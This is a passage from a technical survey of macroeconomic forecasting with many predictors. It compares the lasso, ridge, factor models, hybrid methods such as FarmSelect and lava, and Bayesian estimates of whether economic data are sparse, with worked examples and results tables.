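In one of their simulations, three of 300 candidate predictors affected a yes-or-no outcome, and three factors drove all the candidates. With 200 observations, FarmSelect found exactly the right predictors in 94% of runs and the lasso in 7%. When the candidates were uncorrelated, the rates were 97% and 95%, so the adjustment did not make selection less accurate. However, even when factors drove the candidates, the lasso included all three true predictors in 98% of runs. It usually erred by adding about ten useless ones, which may do little harm to forecasts.

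They also forecast the extra return from holding two- to five-year US government bonds for a year instead of a one-year bond. The predictors were 134 FRED-MD series, and each forecast used the previous 120 months of data. The table gives the out-of-sample R-squared relative to the average return over those months, and the average number of predictors selected.

| Maturity | FarmSelect | Lasso | Eight principal components | Predictors, FarmSelect | Predictors, lasso |
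|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 8.8 | 22.7 |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 8.9 | 21.4 |
| 4 years | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 9.0 | 20.7 |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 9.2 | 20.2 |

FarmSelect's mean squared errors were 2–4% lower than the lasso's and 5–7% lower than those of principal components, and it selected fewer than half as many predictors as the lasso. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the four maturities tend to move together and successive one-year returns share eleven months, so the 312 forecasts cover only 26 separate years. The data also had an unusually strong factor structure. The first component explained more than 60% of the variance of the predictors, compared with 13.7% in Stock and Watson's data, which suggests that the two studies prepared their series differently.

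Fan, Masini and Medeiros turn the same idea into a general forecasting method, FarmPredict. The forecaster first removes observed influences, such as trend or seasonality, from each series and estimates the factors from what remains. A lasso then predicts the target's idiosyncratic component from past idiosyncratic components of all the series, while a separate regression predicts the factors from their own past. The forecast is the sum of these parts. They report that FarmPredict forecast macroeconomic series much better than principal components alone.

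Both methods depend on separating the factors cleanly from the rest of the variation in the predictors. In the theory for FarmSelect, the error has two parts: one of order √(ln k/T), as for any lasso, and one of order 1/√k from estimating the factors. With k = 130 series and T = 659 months, these are 0.086 and 0.088, ignoring constants, so the second part is not negligible. The theory no longer applies if the factors are weak.

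The number of factors also matters. If the forecaster keeps too few, the remaining parts of the predictors still share a factor and the original problem returns. *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning* (2020) explains that the usual procedure needs the correct number, but that Fan and Liao's method only needs the forecaster to keep at least as many factors as there really are. Their method estimates the factors as weighted averages of the series, with the weights set in advance.

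### Lava

Chernozhukov, Hansen and Liao (2015), in *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals*, combine the two kinds of model without estimating factors. They write each coefficient as the sum of a dense part β and a sparse part δ, then choose both to minimise

sum of squared errors + λ₂(β₁² + … + βₖ²) + λ₁(|δ₁| + … + |δₖ|)

The ridge penalty spreads small effects over all the predictors, and the lasso penalty allows a few predictors to have large effects. The elastic net also uses these two penalties but applies both to the whole coefficient.

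When the predictors are uncorrelated, lava can treat each least-squares estimate b separately, minimising (b − β − δ)² + λ₂β² + λ₁|δ|. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the best β for a given δ is (b − δ)/2. Substituting this leaves ½(b − δ)² + |δ| to minimise, so δ is zero if b is between −1 and 1, and otherwise equals b moved towards zero by 1.

An estimate of 3.0 therefore gives δ = 2.0 and β = 0.5, for a total of 2.5. An estimate of 1.2 gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and one of 0.4 gives 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The table compares other rules with the same penalties. The lasso and ridge columns differ in scale from the earlier example because the squared error here has no factor of ½.

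| Estimate | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Lava | Post-lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Lava shrinks large estimates like the lasso and small ones like ridge, in each case following whichever method shrinks the estimate less. The elastic net does the reverse. Post-lava re-estimates the sparse part without a penalty, which removes the bias in the large coefficients. Neither version normally sets a coefficient to zero, so although lava can forecast well in a sparse problem, it does not produce a short list of predictors. Lava estimates the sum of a coefficient's sparse and dense parts, which is enough for forecasting, but it cannot reliably separate them.

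Lava's advantage is greatest when a few large effects stand out from many small ones. Suppose there are 130 coefficients, each estimated with a standard error of 1, and one true coefficient is 10 while the others are 1. The formulas of Chernozhukov and colleagues give lava with λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1 an average squared error of 0.54, compared with 0.64 for the best ridge penalty, 0.71 for the best lasso penalty and 1 for least squares. Ridge has to shrink the large coefficient too much or the small ones too little, and the lasso has a similar difficulty.

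With correlated predictors, lava is closely related to FarmSelect. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that lava's sparse part solves a lasso on transformed data, from which a ridge regression has removed much of the common movement. In the one-factor example with 100 standardised predictors and λ₂ = 1, the transformation shrinks the common movement to 14% of its original size and all other movements to 82%. FarmSelect removes the common movement completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Lava requires the forecaster to choose two penalties, but not a number of factors.

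With ideal penalties, lava cannot do worse than ridge or the lasso, because it becomes ridge when its lasso penalty is infinite and the lasso when its ridge penalty is infinite. That guarantee does not cover penalties estimated from data, but in the paper's simulations lava still outperformed ridge, the lasso and the elastic net when cross-validation chose the penalties. The simulations used artificial data and did not test economic forecasts.

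### Forecasting the components of GDP

Jokubaitis and colleagues tested several combinations on the main components of GDP: investment, private consumption, exports and imports. They had up to 2,400 monthly series and forecast each quarter from early 2005 to early 2019. Their own method, LASSO-PC, works as follows:

1. Use the lasso to select series that help to predict the target.
2. Convert the selected series to principal components.
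3. Forecast each selected series from its own past, and combine these forecasts into forecasts of the components.
4. Use a second lasso to estimate the coefficients on the components, and apply them to the component forecasts.

The table gives root mean squared errors for US investment. A nowcast is an estimate for the current quarter, for which some monthly data are already available. The relaxed lasso re-estimates the coefficients on the selected series with a lighter penalty.

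| Method | Nowcast, expanding window | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Nowcast, 13-year window | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Relaxed lasso | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| LASSO-PC | 1.01 | 1.37 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 1.46 | 1.76 |
| Factor model, targeted predictors | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.99 |
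| Factor model, all series | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Past values of investment only | 1.48 | 1.77 | 1.91 | 1.49 | 1.93 | 2.01 |

Targeting helped the factor model most with nowcasts, reducing the mean squared error by 28% with an expanding window and by 59% with a 13-year window. For forecasts two quarters ahead, targeting made almost no difference with the expanding window and made forecasts worse with the 13-year window.

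In the expanding-window test, LASSO-PC was significantly more accurate at every horizon than the factor model with all series. But it was not significantly different from the factor model with targeted predictors, and it was only slightly better than the relaxed lasso, which used the same selected series. Best subset methods with extra shrinkage did better two quarters ahead, with errors as low as 1.49 and 1.52 in the two windows.

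Some of LASSO-PC's accuracy may come from how it forecasts the components rather than from combining factors with selection. In a separate comparison, Jokubaitis and colleagues kept the selected series and the components the same but changed how they forecast the components. Forecasting the individual series first, as in step 3, gave an error of 1.36 one quarter ahead, compared with 1.51 for forecasting the components directly. That difference is larger than the one between LASSO-PC and the relaxed lasso.

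The results for Germany, France, Italy and Spain were mixed. LASSO-PC improved forecasts of investment fairly consistently, but forecasts of other components less so. Factor models without selection did better than the sparse methods in some cases, including Spanish exports and French consumption. For Italian consumption, hardly any method produced better nowcasts than past values alone. LASSO-PC was a fairly safe choice but often not the best one, with a median rank across the four countries of 5.5 out of 19 methods for nowcasts and 6 for forecasts one quarter ahead.

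### More choices, less data

A combined method needs enough data to estimate its additional parts. In the example y = f + 0.5e₁ + u, suppose the forecaster knows the factor and uses the lasso to search 130 idiosyncratic components, with the cautious penalty of 4.2 standard errors from the earlier lasso example. With 659 months of data, the search lowers the expected squared error by 0.22, out of the 0.25 that the factor alone would miss. With 119 months, it lowers the error by only 0.10. If the true coefficient on e₁ were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the search would reduce the error by only 0.01 with 659 months and by almost nothing with 119. A lighter penalty would find more of the signal but also select more irrelevant components.

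Combined methods also have more settings to choose. The lasso needs one penalty, and a basic factor model needs a number of factors. FarmPredict needs both, plus the number of past values to use for the factors and the idiosyncratic components. LASSO-PC needs two penalties and a time-series model for each selected series. If a forecaster tries ten values for each of two settings, there are 100 combinations, and the one with the lowest error in a short validation period may be lowest by chance.

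Researchers face the same risk when they compare methods. Jokubaitis and colleagues started with only 52 quarters of data and compared 19 methods on 20 GDP series at several horizons, so some variant was likely to look good in almost every case. They also found that a 16-year window gave better nowcasts of US investment than the 13-year window they had chosen, but they learned this only from the results, which a forecaster in 2005 would not have had.

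## When the rival methods give nearly the same forecast

On standard macroeconomic data, sparse and dense models often give nearly the same forecast, so the choice between them matters less to a forecaster. This happens even though a lasso equation may use ten series while ridge and factor models use all of them. The forecasts agree because the series move closely together, which is easiest to show algebraically for ridge and factor regression.

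### Ridge in principal-component coordinates

A forecast that is linear in the k predictors is also linear in their k principal components. Let d be the eigenvalue of one component, which is its variance in the sample, so that its squared values over T months sum to Td. Let c be the sum, over the same months, of the component times y. Because the components are uncorrelated, least squares gives this one a coefficient of c/(Td). Replacing the predictors with their components leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged, so the ridge penalty keeps its form and the ridge coefficient is c/(Td + λ). Ridge therefore multiplies the least-squares coefficient by

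d/(d + λ/T)

Factor regression multiplies the leading coefficients by 1 and the rest by 0. The table shows the multipliers for three components when λ/T is 10.

| Eigenvalue | Least squares | One factor | Two factors | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, describe factor regression as hard thresholding of the components and ridge as soft thresholding. The two methods treat the first and third components almost identically. They differ on the middle one, which factor regression either keeps whole or drops, and ridge halves. If the eigenvalues fell from 100 to 1 with none in between, the two methods would differ little.

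The usual lasso does not fit this scheme because it penalises coefficients on the original series. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) includes versions that penalise coefficients on the components, to check whether the forecasting equation needs only a few of them.

### De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin's comparison

De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, ran all three methods on 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003. They forecast industrial production growth and the change in annual consumer-price inflation, both over the next twelve months. Each forecast, beginning in 1970, used the previous ten years of data. The benchmark was a random walk with drift, which uses none of the candidate predictors.

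They tried between 1 and 75 components. For the lasso, they reset the penalty every month to keep the number of selected predictors fixed, also at between 1 and 75. For ridge, they chose penalties that left between 10% and 90% of the target's variance unexplained in the first sample, then held them fixed. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the benchmark for settings that worked well. The last two columns give each forecast's variance relative to the target's, and its correlation with the ten-component forecast.

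| Target and method | 1971–2002 | 1971–1984 | 1985–2002 | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production, ten components | 0.54 | 0.34 | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Production, ridge (λ = 292) | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Production, lasso with ten predictors | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Inflation, three components | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.55 | not given |
| Inflation, ten components | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.71 | 0.63 | 1 |
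| Inflation, ridge (λ = 528) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Inflation, lasso with ten predictors | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.14 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

At good settings, the three methods had similar errors, and the setting mattered more than the method. The production ratio rose to 1.56 with 75 components and to 1.10 with 75 lasso predictors. Ridge's accuracy varied little over a wide range of settings. With λ from roughly half to ten times the number of series, which left 30% to 70% of the variance unexplained, the ratios were 0.56 to 0.64 for production and 0.62 to 0.66 for inflation. The ridge and lasso forecasts were most similar to the component forecasts at or near their own most accurate settings.

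The methods failed together too. After 1985, most settings did worse than the benchmark, and none beat it by more than 5%.

Highly correlated forecasts can still differ. For production, the ten-component forecast varied about 1.6 times as widely as the ridge forecast, and the variance of the gap between them was about 22% of the target's variance. The lasso figures need more caution because the paper prints the same seven correlations for production and inflation, which suggests a copying error in one row. It gives no correlation between ridge and the lasso, but the production figures of 0.93 and 0.85 imply one between 0.60 and 0.98.

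### The predictors that the lasso chose

The lasso's forecasts were more stable than its choice of predictors. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin's 2006 working paper lists the roughly ten series the lasso chose in January 1970 and in December 2001. The two lists for production have no series in common, and the two for inflation share only building permits in the Midwest. In 1970 the lasso chose financial-sector employment and the inflation-adjusted money supply for both targets. By 2001 it had dropped those two series and chose a survey index of commodity prices for both targets.

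The published paper also reports that the choices generally stayed within the same economic categories. This fits the earlier point that chance decides which of two similar series is selected when they are substitutes. But the economy could also have changed over thirty years, and two lists are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Why ridge approaches the factor forecast

De Mol and colleagues also proved that ridge can match a forecast based on known factors in large samples. They assume that y depends on a few factors, that these affect a substantial share of the predictors, and that the idiosyncratic components are only weakly correlated. The ridge forecast then converges to the known-factor forecast as k and T grow, at any relative speed, if λ grows in proportion to

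k × T^(½ + δ)

for some δ between 0 and ½.

The multiplier d/(d + λ/T) approaches 1 for the factors, because their eigenvalues d grow in proportion to k while λ/T grows more slowly. If k and T grow together, the multiplier approaches 0 for the other components, because λ/T still grows without limit while their true eigenvalues stay bounded. In the limit, soft thresholding therefore becomes hard thresholding, which keeps the factors in full and drops the other components.

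The 2008 proof showed the gap shrinking only like T^(−¼), even with the best δ and enough predictors. At that rate, halving the gap takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for principal components. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2024) later proved, in *The asymptotic equivalence of ridge and principal component regression with many predictors*, that the two methods converge at the same rate under an approximate factor structure. Boot and Keijsers reach the same conclusion for strong factors.

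### How a few series can stand in for a factor

These proofs cover ridge but not the lasso. The earlier one-factor example, in which each predictor is the factor plus independent noise of equal variance, shows why a short equation can also work. Any m predictors leave an error with a variance of 1/(m + 1) in the estimate of the factor, whose own variance is one, so the share they recover is

m/(m + 1)

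| Predictors used (m) | Share of the factor recovered | Correlation with the forecast from all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

The first five series recover 83% of the factor, and the other 95 add 16 percentage points. There are about 75 million ways to pick five series from 100, and in this example all of them forecast equally well. Two sets of five with no series in common give forecasts with a correlation of 0.83. When real data have several factors, the chosen series have to cover each one that matters for y. In De Mol and colleagues' test, a lasso forecast using one predictor had a correlation of only 0.05 with the component forecast.

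Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025) show in *Bad estimation, good prediction* that when a few hidden variables drive both y and the predictors, the absolute coefficients have a bounded sum, however many predictors there are. In the one-factor example, 100 coefficients of 1/101 sum to 0.99, and 1,000 coefficients of 1/1,001 sum to 0.999. The lasso penalises that sum, not the number of non-zero coefficients, so it need not lose much accuracy when the equation is dense in this way.

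In one study's simulations, three hidden variables drove up to 10,000 predictors, each observed 100 times. As predictors were added, the lasso's forecasts improved while its coefficient estimates got worse. However, forecasts were often much worse when there were as many predictors as observations. Separate sets of predictors also gave similar accuracy, both in the simulations and in breast-cancer data.

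### What similar accuracy cannot settle

A five-series forecast can therefore be accurate in an economy where every series matters. Likewise, a factor forecast can be accurate when only one series matters. Suppose that y depends only on x₁, and that one common factor explains 90% of the variance of every predictor. A forecast from the factor then captures 90% of what x₁ explains and has a correlation of 0.95 with the correct forecast. In the dense example, the five-series forecast had a correlation of 0.92 with the full one, so a researcher who saw only the forecasts could not tell the two economies apart.

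Unstable selection does not show whether the true equation is sparse either. When a true predictor has close substitutes, the lasso may switch among them even if the equation is sparse. De Mol and colleagues concluded in 2006 that their data showed collinearity rather than sparsity, but a dataset can have both, as the earlier factor examples showed.

A forecaster can still choose on practical grounds. A short equation is easier to maintain, but it gives each series more weight, so an error in one series affects the forecast more. In the one-factor example, a one-unit error in a single series moves the five-series forecast by 0.17 and the hundred-series forecast by 0.01. De Mol and colleagues conjecture that using many series gives similar protection against relationships that change over time.

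### When the methods part

Ridge and principal components forecasts diverge when factors are weak. Ridge needs a lighter penalty to preserve a factor with a small eigenvalue, but a lighter penalty also lets through more noise. Boot and Keijsers prove that ridge can then converge more slowly than principal components, especially when predictors greatly outnumber observations. In their simulations with independent noise, principal components with the correct number of factors always forecast better than ridge.

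In small samples, a noise component can have a larger eigenvalue than a weak factor if the idiosyncratic components depend on their own past. Suppose the second component is noise with an eigenvalue of 10, and the third is the factor with an eigenvalue of 9. Factor regression with two components would include the noise and omit the factor. Ridge with λ/T at 10 would keep both, multiplying their coefficients by 0.50 and 0.47 respectively.

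Boot and Keijsers compared principal components with ridge on 127 FRED-MD variables from 1980 to 2023. Principal components beat ridge for about 10% of the variables when the estimation window had slightly more months than predictors, and for close to 40% when it had a third as many months as predictors. Ridge won more often throughout, but its lead narrowed as the window shortened, as the theory predicts. These counts don't measure the size of the wins, and many of the variables move together.

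The forecasts differ more when the target depends on a minor component. If y depends only on the component with eigenvalue 1 in the first table, two-factor regression misses the whole signal. Ridge shrinks the coefficient to 9% of its value and so misses 83% of the signal's variance. The lasso can do much better if that component consists mainly of one or a few series, but not if it is spread thinly over many.

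When the predictors are uncorrelated, they have no common structure to make the methods' forecasts similar. The true eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are all equal, so the leading sample components reflect chance. Five components from 130 such predictors would capture about 4% of the signal on average. Ridge would shrink every direction by about the same proportion, and the lasso would do well only if a few coefficients stood out. No series could substitute for another, so the accuracy of a short equation would be much stronger evidence of whether the true one is sparse.

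## Do economic data favour sparse models?

Sparse and dense models can produce similar forecasts, so forecast accuracy alone cannot show how many predictors matter. Giannone and colleagues tried to estimate that number in six well-known economic datasets in a 2021 *Econometrica* paper subtitled "The Illusion of Sparsity". Their method allows for both sparse and dense models, but only one dataset, on murder rates in US states, looked clearly sparse. Critics have argued that the study's results depend on the prior, and other researchers have found evidence against sparsity in the murder data too.

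### A prior that allows both answers

The method uses a spike-and-slab prior. Each candidate predictor's coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q (the spike). Otherwise, it comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance vγ² (the slab), where v is the noise variance. The probability of inclusion, q, controls sparsity, and γ² controls shrinkage. A smaller γ² pulls the non-zero coefficients closer to zero. Setting q to one gives ridge regression.

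Giannone and colleagues estimate both numbers. They start with a flat prior on q, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For γ², they put a flat prior on the share of variance that the predictors explain. With standardised predictors, that share is

R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1)

The prior links model size to shrinkage. Suppose that 130 candidate predictors explain 20% of the variance, and let q be the probability that each one is included. If q is 0.04, about five predictors matter, and their coefficients have a prior standard deviation of 0.22 times that of the noise. If q is 1, all 130 matter, and the prior standard deviation falls to 0.04 times that of the noise. The prior therefore allows for a few large effects or many small ones. Without shrinkage, only selection would protect against overfitting, and Giannone and colleagues note that such a method would find sparsity almost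 by construction.

A flat prior on q makes every model size equally likely, from no predictors to all 130, so equations of different sizes can have very different probabilities. The 286 million equations with five predictors together have a probability of 1/131, the same as the single equation with all 130.

A simulation algorithm then draws thousands of equations in proportion to their posterior probability. An individual predictor's inclusion probability is the share of these draws that contain it. Because the prior on model size is flat, the posterior probability of a size is proportional to the product of its predictive densities for each observation given the earlier ones. The posterior therefore also measures how well each size forecast the data. A size whose total log predictive score (the log of this product) is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

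### Recovering a known answer

To check the method, Giannone and colleagues generated artificial data with 200 observations on 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. The predictors explained 5%, 25% or 50% of the variance, the range found in the real datasets. For each combination, they created 100 datasets and recorded the most probable value of q.

When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates clustered around the true value. At 5%, they clustered at zero whatever the true value was, so the method tends to overstate sparsity when the predictors together explain little. The lasso, with its penalty set according to theory, was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained much of the variance. When all 100 mattered, it set most of the coefficients to zero.

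The method also did well when the noise had heavy tails and a changing variance. *Supplement to "Economic Predictions with Big Data"* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) reports similar results when the non-zero coefficients came from a Laplace distribution or from a mixture with two peaks. In another test, five predictors had large effects and the other 95 had small ones with a combined variance of 0.025v, which fits the definition of approximate sparsity. The most probable q was still close to 5%.

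They did find that the method can go wrong when the few predictors that matter are almost identical to common factors that also drive many useless predictors. A weighted sum of the useless ones can then replace the true ones. When the true predictors explained 50% of the variance of y, the method still worked. At 25%, the estimate of q was often high although the equation was sparse. They question whether this counts as a failure, since a dense equation is a good approximation in that case.

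Macroeconomic data often include both an aggregate and its parts. If y depended only on total employment, a dense equation with employment in every sector could forecast y as well as a sparse one with only the total.

### What the six datasets showed

The table lists the datasets and summarises the posterior of q. The candidate predictors exclude those that are always in the equation, such as the constant and the year effects.

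| Variable to predict | Candidates | Observations | Posterior of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production growth | 130 economic series | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Economic growth, 1960–1985 | 60 country characteristics | 90 countries | Peaks at 1 |
| US equity premium | 16 financial and economic series | 68 years | Peaks at 1, but almost flat |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 indicators of firm characteristics | 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
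| Change in murder rates | 284 controls | 576 (48 states, 12 years) | Concentrated near 0 |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 characteristics of judges | 312 (12 circuits, 26 years) | Peaks at 1 |

The equity premium is the return on the S&P 500 share index minus the return on one-month Treasury bills. Its 68 annual observations provide little information about the number of predictors, so they are poor evidence for either sparse or dense models. The growth and court datasets support dense models more strongly. For industrial production, a q of 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, which is far more than a handful but far fewer than all of them.

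In most of the datasets, a higher q went with a smaller γ². Large equations fitted well only with strong shrinkage, and equations with little shrinkage needed fewer predictors. A researcher who uses selection without shrinkage may therefore find a sparse equation only because using fewer predictors reduces estimation error.

### How many predictors, and which ones

An average inclusion probability of 0.23 could mean that 30 of the 130 series are always in the equation and the rest never are, or that each series appears in 23% of the draws. The industrial production results looked more like the second pattern. Some series appeared more often than others, but the algorithm did not systematically exclude any. The stock-return results were similar.

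Only the murder data had a clear pattern, and even there the most important predictor, income squared, appeared in just 65% of the draws. One other control appeared in about 10%, and the rest appeared much less often.

Giannone and colleagues also looked at the draws separately for each value of q. At very low values, a few predictors stood out more clearly in the other datasets too. A researcher who assumes from the start that the equation is small will therefore find a clearer set of predictors than the data justify. But uncertainty about which predictors belong in the equation does not by itself show that the equation is dense, and neither do the lasso's unstable choices.

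### Averaging over many equations

If the data do not identify one equation, a forecaster can use Bayesian model averaging, which combines forecasts from many equations and weights each by its equation's posterior probability. Giannone and colleagues compared this with ridge regression, with averages limited to equations of at most five or ten predictors, and with the single most probable equation of each size. They also tried 21 other sparse procedures, including versions of the lasso, post-lasso and forward stepwise selection. Some kept five or ten predictors; in others, cross-validation or statistical tests determined the number.

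For industrial production and the two financial datasets, they forecast later periods from earlier ones. For growth, they estimated the models on a random half of the countries, predicted the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The tests on murder rates and court rulings combined both approaches.

Except in the murder data, limiting the average to small equations generally reduced accuracy, and relying on one small equation usually reduced it further. One of the other sparse procedures beat the full average in only a few cases, and only slightly. For industrial production, the mean squared error of the least accurate method was at most about 17% above that of the most accurate. The gap was as much as 62% for growth and negligible for stock returns.

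Averaging can beat a single short equation even when the true model is sparse. Suppose that only one of two uncorrelated, standardised predictors matters, with a coefficient of 0.3, and that, given the data, each is equally likely to be the one that matters. Choosing one of them adds nothing to the squared error if the choice is right and 0.18 if it is wrong, or 0.09 on average. Giving both a coefficient of 0.15 adds 0.045 in either case. Comparing the full average with the averages of small equations therefore gives better evidence about density, because both allow for uncertainty about which predictors matter.

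Giannone and colleagues compared the full average with the single equation that, in hindsight, was the most accurate of those the algorithm had drawn. The average's mean squared error was 25% higher for industrial production, 29% higher for growth and 45% higher for court rulings. Part of that gap is overfitting to the test data, since no forecaster could have known in advance which equation to pick.

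### Predictors made of pure noise

Fava and Lopes argue that the method itself makes data look dense. When the slab is narrow, including a useless predictor with a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as excluding it. The algorithm may then include it often, although it contributes almost nothing to the forecast.

They examined each predictor's coefficient in the draws that included it. In the growth data, one predictor appeared in 62% of the draws, but its coefficient was positive in half of these and negative in the rest. Another appeared in 98%, always with a negative coefficient. An economist would treat these two results very differently, but a high average inclusion probability does not distinguish between them.

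Fava and Lopes then added two series of random numbers to five of the datasets, leaving out stock returns. The random series appeared in 2% and 4% of the draws for murder rates, 12% and 21% for industrial production, and 20% and 19% for court rulings. For growth, the figures were 56% and 55%, and for the equity premium they were 71% and 48%.

These figures are less surprising once the role of q is clear. For a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, and given q, γ² and the noise variance, the odds of inclusion are

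q/(1 − q) × (1 + Tγ²)^(−½) × exp[½t² × Tγ²/(1 + Tγ²)]

where t is the predictor's t-statistic and T is the number of observations. The first term is the prior odds. The second penalises inclusion, and the third rewards a good fit. The next table applies the formula with values of q and R² chosen to resemble three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Assumed q and R² | Inclusion if t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Fava and Lopes's noise series |
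|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.23, 20% | 10% | 15% | 39% | 84% | 12%, 21% |
| Growth | 0.70, 50% | 57% | 65% | 84% | 97% | 56%, 55% |
| Equity premium | 0.50, 10% | 42% | 48% | 65% | 86% | 71%, 48% |

With 90 countries and a q of 0.7, a predictor unrelated to growth would appear in 57% of the draws. A high inclusion probability is therefore weak evidence that an individual predictor matters in the smaller datasets. But the experiment does not show that the estimate of q is too high. If all 60 original growth predictors mattered, q would be high, and the method would often include two added noise series too.

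In the growth data, the two noise series were the fifth and sixth least included of 62 predictors. In the equity-premium data, one was the least included of 18 and the other was the third most included. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random series for each dataset, so the 71% figure may partly reflect an unlucky draw.

Their simulation is more direct evidence that small samples cause problems. They generated 68 observations on 16 predictors, as in the equity-premium data, and made the outcome depend on three of them. When those three explained 46% of the variance or more, the method mostly found them. When they explained 28%, two useless predictors appeared in more than half of the draws, and the method had trouble finding one of the three real predictors. Giannone and colleagues' simulations had nearly three times as many observations, so they are limited evidence that the method works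 on a dataset this small.

### Changing the slab

The results also depend on the shape of the slab. Fava and Lopes replaced the Gaussian with a Student t distribution, which makes very large coefficients more likely. With 4 degrees of freedom, the heaviest tails they tried, only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production appeared in more than half of the draws. For court rulings, the number of predictors that appeared in more than half of the draws fell from 106 of 138 to 30. The heavier tails hardly changed the result for murder rates.

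The figure of 7 does not mean that the typical equation had seven predictors. If 7 series each had an inclusion probability of 80% and the other 123 had 15%, the average equation would contain 24. Most of the 130 series were also below 50% with the Gaussian slab, although its results suggested a model with about 30 predictors. Fava and Lopes do not report the posterior of q for the new slab, so their results do not show how far the estimated model size fell. The change for court rulings is harder to discount, because so many predictors moved from above 50% to below it.

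Fava and Lopes suggest that inclusion falls because the t distribution puts less weight near zero. But they adjust its scale so that the prior on R² still holds, and for the same variance, a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has a density at zero about a third higher than a Gaussian's. Inclusion may instead fall because heavy tails can accommodate a few large coefficients without a wide slab for all the others.

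Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform poorly if the Gaussian is a bad approximation to the distribution of the non-zero coefficients. They also tried a slab that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, and say it gave similar results, but they do not report them. Their simulations varied the true coefficients but kept the Gaussian slab, so they did not test the effect of changing the slab on real data. A Laplace distribution also has thinner tails than a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

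Out-of-sample forecasts could help to decide between the two slabs, since a better prior should give higher predictive scores, but Fava and Lopes did not run this comparison. Their results show that the estimated degree of sparsity is sensitive to the prior, especially for court rulings, but not that the sparser estimate is correct.

Fava and Lopes say that their findings do not contradict the original conclusion, and they agree that economists should not assume sparsity without statistical evidence. They also say that their results with the t distribution are not enough to determine whether a dataset is sparse. Giannone and colleagues are similarly modest about their own prior, claiming only that at least some reasonable priors do not lead to sparse results.

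Studies of other data give mixed answers. Gruber and Kastner (2022), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, jointly forecast several US economic variables from the past values of all of them. Whether a sparse or a dense prior forecast better depended on the variable and the period. Averaging the two with weights that changed over time combined their advantages.

*The Co-Pricing Factor Zoo* (2026) puts the same flat prior on the inclusion of risk factors that might explain differences in average returns across assets, and finds strong support for a dense model. A prior favouring sparsity made the model less accurate, but it still outperformed earlier models. Both papers suggest that whether the data favour a sparse model depends on the problem, as it did across the six datasets.

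### Recoding the controls

In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026) also question sparse methods, but for causal estimation, where a researcher wants the effect of one treatment and includes many controls to remove the influence of other variables. Sparse methods select a few of these controls, for example by double selection. Sparsity depends in principle on the choice of coordinates, and they measure how much that choice matters in practice.

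Suppose an outcome has the same average in nine of ten regions and is one unit higher in the tenth. A researcher codes the regions as yes-or-no variables, omitting one as the baseline. If the baseline is one of the nine, only one regional coefficient is non-zero. If it is the tenth region, all nine coefficients are −1. Least squares gives the same estimate of the treatment effect in both cases, but the lasso penalty on these coefficients is nine times as large in the second.

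In one of their three applications, Kolesár and colleagues estimate the effect of abortion on crime, using data from the same source as Giannone and colleagues' murder data. The controls include squares, interactions and time trends. They fill 303 columns, nine of which are redundant, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose which nine to drop. The table shows how the double-selection estimates changed when Kolesár and colleagues dropped different columns or centred the controls at a different point before taking powers.

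| Crime rate | Original estimate (standard error) | Range from dropping different columns | Range from different centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 | −0.239 to 0.107 |
| Property crime | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 | −0.193 to −0.011 |
| Murder | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 | −0.338 to 0.128 |

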